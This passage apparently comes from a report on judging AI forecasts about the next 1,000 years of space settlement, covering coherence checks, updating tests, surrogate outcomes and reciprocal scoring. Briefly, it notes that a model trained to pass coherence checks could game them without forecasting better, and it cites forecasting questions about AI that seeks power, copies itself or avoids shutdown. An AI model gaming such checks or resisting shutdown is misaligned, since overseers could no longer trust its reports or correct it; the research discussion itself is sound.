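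This seems to conflict with a theorem. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends an older proof that moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent one always improves its total Brier score, whatever happens. In the example, both forecasts would move to 0.65:

| What happens | Total squared gap before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dominates in 10,000 years | 0.250 | 0.245 |
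| Somebody dominates, but only after year 1,000 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Somebody dominates within 1,000 years | 0.850 | 0.845 |

The repair is guaranteed to improve the total score of the two forecasts, but not the score of each one. If somebody dominates within 1,000 years, the 1,000-year forecast's score worsens from 0.36 to 0.42, and the gain comes entirely from the other forecast. Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question and not the related ones, which may explain why some of their repairs did harm. The guaranteed gain is also tiny, at 0.005 in total. If an AI's 1,000-year forecast should have been 0.1, moving it from 0.6 to 0.65 would do nothing useful.

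### Newer models and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including several leading ones from 2026. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as a return above zero. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, so they couldn't see their earlier answers.

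Arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than the study of 2024 models, but the stock questions probably make a correlation between coherence and accuracy more likely. Nobody can predict much about the next day's return, so a good forecast is close to the historical frequency, and the models may differ mainly in how carefully they work that out. Random errors in a careless model's answers will make them both less coherent and less accurate. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if coherence had nothing to do with understanding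 the stock market.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that coherence depends heavily on how people ask for a forecast. They gave GPT-OSS-120B notes in which the person requesting the forecast mentioned, for example, that their phone battery was at 70%, that they felt optimistic, or that they knew little about forecasting but guessed 70%. Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold. Adding a relevant news headline also made the forecasts less coherent.

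Asking for all 14 probabilities in one session, by contrast, removed nearly all the incoherence, because the model could make the numbers add up. A body that asked for the whole thousand-year forecast at once might get a coherent set of answers that the AI would contradict in the next conversation. It would learn more by asking the questions separately, in several wordings and with irrelevant details added. If the answers for equal shares ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, at least one would be wrong by 0.2 or more, and the body would have much less reason to trust the forecast difference between the two rules.

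Andrews and Sarkar also asked for the return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead, given that the company still existed. The arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, compared with 0.002 for the next day. The profit didn't increase between 2 and 10 years, which is mildly encouraging, but predicting one day's return in 2035 is much like predicting tomorrow's. A forecast about institutions in the year 3000 also has to account for changes that don't show up in the past 60 days.

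A low arbitrage profit also doesn't rule out violations elsewhere, because it covers only the questions asked. Adding questions can raise it but never lower it, so AIs need to be compared on the same list. Checking a very large list completely may be impractical. Dragonevskiy points out that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly as the number of questions grows.

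### Forecasts that are legal but implausible

Leading models now make few purely logical errors, but their forecasts can obey every law of probability and still make little sense. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives an example in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. Suppose an AI gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, there is a 7/8, or about 88%, chance that it invades Austria.

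FutureSearch had an AI model review forecasts for such implausible combinations and correct them. It measured consistency by the average correction per question, in percentage points. Nine AI agents, able to search only a frozen copy of the web, answered 1,430 yes-or-no backtest questions with horizons of weeks or months. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, had an average correction of 0.96 points and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

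The corrections improved every agent's Brier score, although only four of the improvements were statistically significant and the largest was 0.0031. Less consistent agents tended to improve more. These results are stronger evidence that corrections help than those of the earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the reviewing model could select which number to change.

But that judgment also makes the result harder to interpret. The view that Russia is unlikely to single out Austria depends on knowledge of Europe, unlike the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, which is true everywhere. So the measure partly reflects how closely each agent agrees with the reviewing model. If that model is accurate about current politics, agents that agree with it will tend to be accurate too. Nobody knows whether its assumptions hold for interstellar settlements. An AI whose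 forecasts about them were unusual but correct might need large corrections and look inconsistent.

FutureSearch argues that the consistency measure applies equally to 30-day and 30-year questions because it needs no outcomes. This shows that the measure can be computed at any horizon, but its link to accuracy has been observed only over weeks and months. FutureSearch calls consistency the best signal available today about which agents to trust at horizons too long to score, though it wouldn't rely on any single number for forecasts over decades.

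### Consistency over time

Forecasts made at different times should also be consistent. If a forecaster expects its estimate to be higher next year, it should raise the estimate now. Today's probability should equal the probability the forecaster expects, on average, to give later, a condition mathematicians call the martingale property.

Suppose the AI gives equal shares a probability of 0.6 today, and gives a probability of 0.5 that the major powers will sign a treaty next year against monopolies in space. If it would raise its forecast for equal shares to 0.8 after a signing, it must lower it to 0.4 after a failure, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If it would lower it only to 0.5, its forecast today should have been 0.65.

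A single large change doesn't reveal a violation, since surprising news can justify it. Over many questions, though, the starting forecasts shouldn't predict the changes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests this by fitting a line between a model's initial probability and its later change. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to go up and low ones down, as they would if the model were mainly reinforcing its first opinion. With a slope of 0.05, the change in a forecast that starts at 0.9 is on average 0.04 higher than the change in one that starts at 0.1.

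He and colleagues followed six models from 2024 and 2025 as they reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions on scientific papers. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. In forecasting, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores, but He and colleagues could not establish the same link for the decisions on papers. They measured how probabilities changed during a model's own reasoning, not in response to news, and they used another model to estimate those probabilities from the text. The higher figure for opinions matters here because questions about distant institutions may resemble those disputes more than they resemble questions about next month's events.

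Economists have a second test, which asks whether a forecaster changes its mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If a forecaster updates rationally, its expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. For a change from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

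(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

By the martingale property, *p*′ equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Their example is the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads. It starts at 0.25, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875.

| Tosses | Probability over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 |
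| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |

The average movement is also 0.1875. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than there should have been. They also found that prices for sports events on a large betting market moved by close to the right amount, after they removed the rapid fluctuations.

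This test can produce a result on the thousand-year forecast within a few years. At 0.6 the uncertainty is 0.24, so a rational forecaster should expect a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of 0.24 over the whole period. If news arrived evenly, the forecast would typically change by about 1.5 percentage points a year. An AI that switched between 0.6 and 0.7 every week would add about 0.52 a year, more than twice the movement expected over 1,000 years. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a rational forecaster starting at 0.6 has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding a total of about 2.6, which this AI would pass in about five years.

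Random variation in the answers can produce the same result, though. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied both tests to AI agents, warns that measurement noise can make a rational agent seem to overreact. If the AI's weekly answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the noise adds about 0.09 a year. The body could reduce this by asking several times each week and averaging the answers.

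The test is much weaker against an AI that changes its mind too little. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series with very little movement can't prove that a forecaster is irrational. An AI that said 0.6 every week for a century would pass, and that might even be the right response if the news in that time was uninformative. The test also can't detect any error in updating from exactly 0.5.

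One could also reward an AI for predicting its own later forecasts. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* considers such a scheme and concludes that the final reward has to depend on what actually happened. Otherwise the AI could make arbitrary predictions, as long as they agreed with the later ones.

### Does coherence predict accuracy over centuries?

The studies that link consistency to accuracy used questions that resolved after a day, or after weeks or months. To apply their results to forecasts over centuries, we need to know what kind of error the checks detect. Coherence checks can detect only errors that make a forecaster's answers contradict one another, such as giving different answers to two wordings of one question. If a forecaster overestimates the stability of every institution, its forecasts can still be consistent with one another, and the checks won't detect the error.

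An AI's forecasts can have errors that contradict one another and errors that fit together. If the two kinds are independent, the squares of their typical sizes add up to the expected increase in the Brier score. For example, an AI with typical errors of 0.05 of the first kind and 0.30 of the second would have an expected increase of 0.0925, while one with 0.15 and 0.10 would have an expected increase of 0.0325.

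| | More coherent AI | Less coherent AI |
|---|---|---|
| From errors that contradict one another | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| From errors that fit together | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Total increase in Brier score | 0.0925 | 0.0325 |

The more coherent AI does almost three times as badly. Ranking AIs by coherence can still work well for short-range forecasts, because leading models draw on much the same news and may share most of their mutually consistent errors. In long-range forecasts, these errors could easily be larger and differ more from one AI to another.

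FutureSearch replies that it is hard to be consistent but wrong, because many forecasts that each seem reasonable would have to be wrong in a coordinated way. That is a fair point for questions about the next few months, although most forecasters were consistent but wrong when they underestimated AI progress. For distant questions, one wrong assumption is enough to make many forecasts wrong while keeping them consistent with one another.

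Imagine two AIs that disagree about what restrains a growing holder. The first expects small holders to form alliances under equal shares but not under first claim. The second expects people to sell their equal shares to a few buyers, while first claim scatters holders too widely for anyone to dominate. Each assumes a fixed yearly risk under each rule and calculates all its answers from it. These are their probabilities that nobody dominates:

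| | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI, equal shares | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| First AI, first claim | 0.79 | 0.10 | almost 0 |
| Second AI, equal shares | 0.79 | 0.10 | almost 0 |
| Second AI, first claim | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

Both AIs can pass all ten checks at every horizon, since each can derive all its answers from a single probability distribution, yet they recommend opposite rules. The body could find out why by asking about alliances and sales of shares, but it would then be judging the AIs' assumptions, and it couldn't use coherence to determine which are right.

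Training can also weaken any link between coherence and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass the checks could learn to do so without forecasting better. An AI that says 50% for every simple question passes several of the checks. OpenForesight's training instead rewarded accuracy on news questions, and this also made long-term predictions more consistent.

Dragonevskiy tried training small language models to be coherent by penalising them for the profit a trader could make from their answers. The profit from questions and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the training runs ended in uninformative answers. An extra penalty for poor calibration prevented this in a later experiment. Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters was almost perfectly coherent but nearly certain of its answers to most questions, and Dragonevskiy attributes part of its apparent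 coherence to that overconfidence.

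## Using nearer questions as stand-ins for distant ones

Two AIs can each hold a consistent view of the next 1,000 years and still recommend opposite rules, and coherence checks can't show which is right. Events in the next ten or twenty years might help, if the AIs' views also lead to predictions about those years. An intermediate question is one that resolves soon and that people ask because it may bear on a distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who wants to know whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100. That person could first ask how hot the world will be in 2040. Conditional forecasts link the two questions by stating what the forecaster would believe about 2100 after each possible answer.

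### What an answer in 2040 would add

Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.5 that by 2040 an independent inspectorate will be able to examine every launch beyond Earth orbit. It gives a probability of 0.8 that nobody dominates under equal shares if the inspectorate exists, and 0.4 if it doesn't. Since the AI considers the two cases equally likely, its overall forecast is 0.6.

The uncertainty of a forecast, *p*(1 − *p*), is also called its variance.

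| By 2040 | Probability | Forecast for equal shares | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate exists | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| No inspectorate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The variance today is 0.24, so the answer removes 0.04 on average, or a sixth. All of the reduction comes from the "yes" case, because a forecast of 0.4 is exactly as uncertain as one of 0.6. In general, if the near event has probability *q* and the two conditional forecasts are *a* and *b*, the answer removes

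*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)².

So an informative question has an uncertain answer and a large difference between *a* and *b*.

A sixth of the variance is a lot for a question that resolves in 14 years. If the risk of dominance is the same every year, as in the earlier calculation, watching for 14 years to see whether anyone comes to dominate would remove only about 1%.

However, the one-sixth figure is the AI's own estimate of how much it would learn, and it is correct only if the 0.8 and the 0.4 are correct. The events of 2040 test only the 0.5, and they barely test that, since a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. A second AI might swap the two conditional forecasts because it fears that one holder would take over an inspectorate with so much power. Both AIs would forecast 0.6 today. After 2040 one would move to 0.8 and the other to 0.4, but their scores would still be identical.

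A conditional forecast also doesn't necessarily describe cause and effect. Countries that agree to inspections may be the kind that would have shared space peacefully anyway. If so, creating an inspectorate to get the 0.8 might achieve very little.

### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the intermediate questions whose answers would most change people's forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. The experts were unrepresentative, as 13 of them put the extinction risk above 10%.

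Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it, usually at three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The interviewee also estimated the probability of extinction given each event. The resulting diagram of events and probabilities is a conditional tree.

Most of the events were too vague to forecast, so a team of question writers turned them into 75 precise questions. They looked for ways a question could resolve "yes" even if the event the expert had in mind didn't happen, or "no" even if it did. For example, one question is whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. It resolves "yes" if they keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or pass one of several similar thresholds for bank accounts, travel, internet access, housing and jobs.

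Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts also rated some of the questions. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

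The ratings show what percentage of the uncertainty about extinction a person expects the answer to remove. They use entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), instead of variance. By this measure the inspectorate question would remove 12.8% of the uncertainty about equal shares, somewhat less than a sixth. These are some of the average ratings:

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
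|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| High spending on AI, with poor prospects for safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
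| No AI is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Best of the ten popular questions | 2030 | 0.28% | – |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2.5% of the time. The popular questions are a weak comparison, though, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for clues about extinction.

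Even the best question removed just over 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and that rating depended on one person's strong opinion. The 3.55% rating for the question about AI shutting people out did too. One superforecaster gave this event a probability of only 0.5%, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Measured by variance instead of entropy, the same answer would have scored only about 5%, because entropy gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. With only eight people, the ranking could easily have come out differently.

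The experts expected to learn far more from questions with deadlines between 2040 and 2070, which averaged 5.9%, than from those resolving by 2030, which averaged 0.63%. The superforecasters saw little difference. If the experts are right, the questions that resolve soonest are the least informative, which is a problem for anyone who has to make a decision soon.

Several answers together can change a forecast more than one alone. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that AI would cause mass deaths, the response would be ineffective, and experts would consider extinction-level pathogens feasible. If all three happened, their average probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%.

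In all these ratings, forecasters predict how they will change their own minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether people update as they said they would. That would be a useful test of the forecasters' consistency, but it wouldn't show whether the events make extinction more likely.

### Why one answer rarely settles a dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would bring opposing camps closer together. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists had argued for months without agreeing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the same institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median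 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

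One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

There is a mathematical reason why such questions are hard to find. By the martingale property, a person can't expect the answer to change their forecast on average. If two people agree on how likely a "yes" is, the average gap between them after the answer can't be smaller than the gap today. An answer that brings them together in one case must drive them at least as far apart in the other, after weighting by probability. The gap can shrink on average only if they disagree about the near question itself, as these two AIs do:

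| | Chance of an inspectorate by 2040 | Equal shares if it exists | Equal shares if not | Forecast today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Second AI | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Either answer will reduce their disagreement from 0.50 to 0.15 and give them very different scores. If the inspectorate exists, the first AI's Brier score is 0.04 and the second's is 0.81. A body comparing several AIs should therefore look for near questions on which they give different probabilities.

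The two camps in the collaboration had few disagreements of this kind. The institute found that their expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of the gap between them. The participants differed more about how soon AI would far surpass people, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how much to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were surprisingly close. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy in that time. The forecasts were close partly because this question covers more outcomes than the one about 2100. But the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. Two AIs could similarly agree on a thousand-year forecast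 while expecting quite different histories, and the answers to questions about the next few decades could show which history was under way.

The direction of an update can depend on a question's wording. In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI shut many people out of ordinary life. A reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered each question, and that the concerned group in the collaboration would lower its forecast after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage.

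### Surrogates in medicine and economics

Medical researchers often face a smaller version of this problem, because they can't always wait to see how long patients live. A cancer trial may instead use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for valid surrogates in 1989. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the outcome must not depend on whether they received the treatment. If a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart, tumour size fails the criterion.

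The heart drugs encainide and flecainide show how badly a surrogate can mislead. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and these drugs suppress the extra beats. Many doctors therefore prescribed them, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs in patients whose extra beats they had been shown to suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how the paradox can arise online, when a change makes people use a service more at first but causes more of them to leave in the long run.

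One remedy is to combine many surrogates, as Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) do in *The Surrogate Index*. Researchers first use older data on other people to find a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term results. They then apply it to everyone in a new experiment and compare the predictions for the treated and untreated groups. In the simplest case, the estimated long-term effect is the sum of the treatment's effects on the surrogates, each multiplied by that surrogate's weight in the formula.

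Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They estimated this effect using only the first few quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare, with a formula based on 13,725 people in three other parts of the state.

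| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so extending the early results would have exaggerated it. With a year and a half of data, the surrogate index came very close to the average effect over nine years. This was a favourable test, because the other three places ran the same programme and the first six quarters were a sixth of the period being averaged. A 1,000-year forecast would need about 167 years of data to match that proportion.

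Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. They took nine randomised trials from poorer countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with results 5 to 20 years after treatment. They hid the final results and estimated them from earlier surveys using ten methods. Every method underestimated the benefits on average, by about 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average true effect was about 0.105 standard deviations, so the estimates were only about half the true size.

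Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons. The surveys probably missed some of the ways a treatment helps, such as improving a child's social skills. The formulas also pulled their predictions towards the average person, which hid some of the difference between the treated and untreated groups. They still consider the method useful as a rough lower limit on the benefit. This use depends on the missing effects being mostly good, which wasn't true of the heart drugs.

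They expected the error to grow with the time between the surrogates and the outcome, but the evidence was inconclusive. One estimate put the growth at 0.009 standard deviations a year, which over ten years would nearly equal the average true effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out no growth. Researchers also tend to follow up trials for many years when they expect the effects to last, and those effects are easier to predict.

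They also found that more accurate formulas for predicting the outcome did not give noticeably better estimates of the treatment's effect. This is a warning about forecasts in general, because a short-term measure can predict very accurately who will do well and still fail to show what the treatment changes.

### Why surrogates fit cosmic allocation badly

The choice between equal shares and first claim corresponds to the treatment in these studies. If the inspectorate met Prentice's criterion, the choice of rule would make no further difference once we knew whether there was an inspectorate. The forecast under first claim would then also be 0.8 with an inspectorate and 0.4 without one, so the overall forecast would have to be between 0.4 and 0.8. But the AI's overall forecast under first claim is 0.1. Its forecasts therefore imply that the rules differ in some other important way, and progress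 towards an inspectorate can't stand in for the whole effect of the choice.

Using more surrogates might fix that, but the method also needs older cases in which someone observed both the surrogates and the final outcome. It assumes that the old and new cases behave alike, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Companies also depend on this assumption when they estimate the long-run effects of changes to their products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports how they do this, describes a simple version of the method that multiplies an early effect by a conversion factor. Cosmic allocation has no earlier cases from which to calculate such a factor, so the 0.8 and the 0.4 have to come from the AI's judgment.

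Athey and colleagues also prove that no result could show their main assumptions to be false when only the new data record the treatment and only the old data record the outcome. They could check the job-training estimate only because they already had nine years of results.

### Choosing questions about space

A good intermediate question must help the body choose between the rules. Suppose the AI would raise both of its forecasts by 0.1 if there were no nuclear war before 2040. The answer would be informative about the future but wouldn't help with the choice, because the difference between the forecasts would stay at 0.5. An inspectorate, however, might affect only the forecast for equal shares. If the forecast for first claim stayed at 0.1, the difference would be 0.7 with an inspectorate and 0.3 without one. If the body considered equal shares worth the trouble only for a gain of at least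 0.4, its decision would depend on whether there was an inspectorate.

The nearer question must also resolve while people can still act on the answer. If the first probes leave in 2035, an answer in 2040 comes too late to help prevent lock-in.

These are four possible questions, each aimed at a different part of the thousand-year forecast:

| Question | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
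| By 2040, can an independent inspectorate examine every launch beyond Earth orbit? | Whether anyone could secretly take more than their share | It tests none of the conditional forecasts |
| Will the largest launch operator's share of all mass sent to orbit be lower in 2035 than in 2030? | Whether anything pulls a leading holder back | It is one case, in a young industry |
| In each of the next five schemes that give citizens tradable shares in public assets, will a tenth of the holders own most of the shares after five years? | Whether equal shares stay equal | Companies on Earth may be a poor guide to star systems |
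| By 2035, will two independent teams calculate that a dust cloud of a stated mass would stop a probe at 99% of the speed of light? | Whether star systems are easy to defend | Both teams could make the same mistake |

The question about tradable shares is probably the most useful, because it tests a causal claim several times. One of the two AIs in the previous chapter expected people to sell their equal shares to a few buyers, and the other did not. Suppose the first AI gives a probability of 0.8 that ownership becomes concentrated in each scheme, and the second gives 0.2. If ownership becomes concentrated in four of the five schemes, and the schemes are independent, the results favour the first AI by 64 to 1. The body would still have to judge how far a result from five years of share ownership applies to 1,000 years of space settlement. But it would have evidence about a mechanism on which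 the AIs disagree, which the inspectorate question can't provide if both AIs give the same probability of an inspectorate.

### Questions written by AI

The conditional trees study took more than 20 interviews and a team of writers, and AI could do much of this work more cheaply. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write forecasting questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Of about 14,000 drafts, 1,499 passed other agents' checks for clarity and difficulty and weren't duplicates. Bosse and colleagues estimate, from a sample checked by a human expert, that about 96% of the final questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. The set included 58 questions about commercial space launches and their regulation.

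AI-written intermediate questions also improved forecasts. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, and a model researched and answered these before another model made the main forecast. The mean Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, a difference of only borderline statistical significance. Some of the gain may come from the extra research, which took place two days later. All the main questions resolved within about three months, so the result is little evidence about horizons of decades.

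Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved "no". Many questions about space treaties would probably have the same problem. If a treaty has only a 2% chance of being signed by the deadline, then by the formula from the inspectorate example, learning the answer would remove only about 0.003 of the variance, even with conditional forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4. Longer deadlines would help, but the body would have to wait longer for answers. The body also needs conditional questions, such as what would happen if a policy were adopted, which Bosse and colleagues leave to future work.

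AI may already be better than people at finding informative questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a very small contest in 2023, in which people and a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 wrote intermediate questions to help forecast outcomes such as the share of married couples that will be same-sex in 2050. Judges who didn't know who had written each question found the model's more informative on average. Current models are far more capable, so they could probably suggest hundreds of good candidates about space. But the judges rated the questions using their own conditional forecasts, and nobody can check the ones about marriage until 2050.

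## Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters, whether AIs or people, for predicting what other good forecasters will say. It can be used at any horizon, even for forecasts about the year 3000, because the scores don't depend on the actual outcome. For the same reason, it can score forecasts of what would happen under either allocation rule, including the one the body rejects. However, forecasters can predict one another very well and still all be wrong about the outcome.

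### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which an organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Members research the question and discuss it within their own group. Each member then predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer that prediction is. If the other group's median for the first claim is 0.15, someone who predicted 0.1 has a squared gap of 0.0025, and someone who predicted 0.6 has a squared gap of 0.2025.

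Members can't see the other group's work, so they have to guess what capable people will conclude. The best guide is usually what the evidence supports. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, the answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Other answers can be Schelling points too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If they all give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by changing alone. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that one person always does the serious modelling, that the others know this, and that everyone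 expects the modelling to produce the same number whoever does it. That last assumption is doubtful for distant outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists studied the same questions for months, and their forecasts still differed widely.

The method can also discourage people from using information that the other group lacks, so Karger and colleagues recommend large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if all 50 rely on the same AI to search, the chance that they all miss it could be close to 90%.

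Reciprocal scoring does have one clear advantage over ordinary conditional forecasting, which is that it can be used for questions about cause and effect. A forecast of how many people will die if a government requires masks may not show what the masks do, because the government may require them only when many people are already dying. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the rule took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody could score answers to that hypothetical against an outcome, but they can be scored against another group's forecast. The body could ask about equal shares and first claim in the same way.

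### A four-week test and a pandemic tournament

Karger and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions in early June 2021 about what would happen on 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid cases in India. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and offered each group different prizes. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

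The table gives median errors. Lower is better, and zero is the average error of the people whose accuracy didn't count. "Full range" also accounts for how high or low each person thought the answer might be.

| Prizes for | People | Best guess | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being close to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being close to the superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
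| Nothing to do with accuracy (a lottery) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Being close to the outcome (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid to match the superforecasters did as well on best guesses as people paid to match the outcome, and slightly worse on the full range. They beat the people in the lottery on both measures.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to be accurate, but only over a horizon of less than four weeks. The scoring also ran in only one direction, because participants were scored on matching the superforecasters, who earned their own prizes for matching the outcome. Participants were told that the best way to match the superforecasters was to be accurate. Two groups forecasting the year 3000 could be scored only against each other.

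The incentive also couldn't give people knowledge they lacked. People paid to match the superforecasters predicted a median of 133 earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more on 30 June. The superforecasters predicted 180 and were more accurate.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each tried to predict the other team's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated deaths under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask rule, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives.

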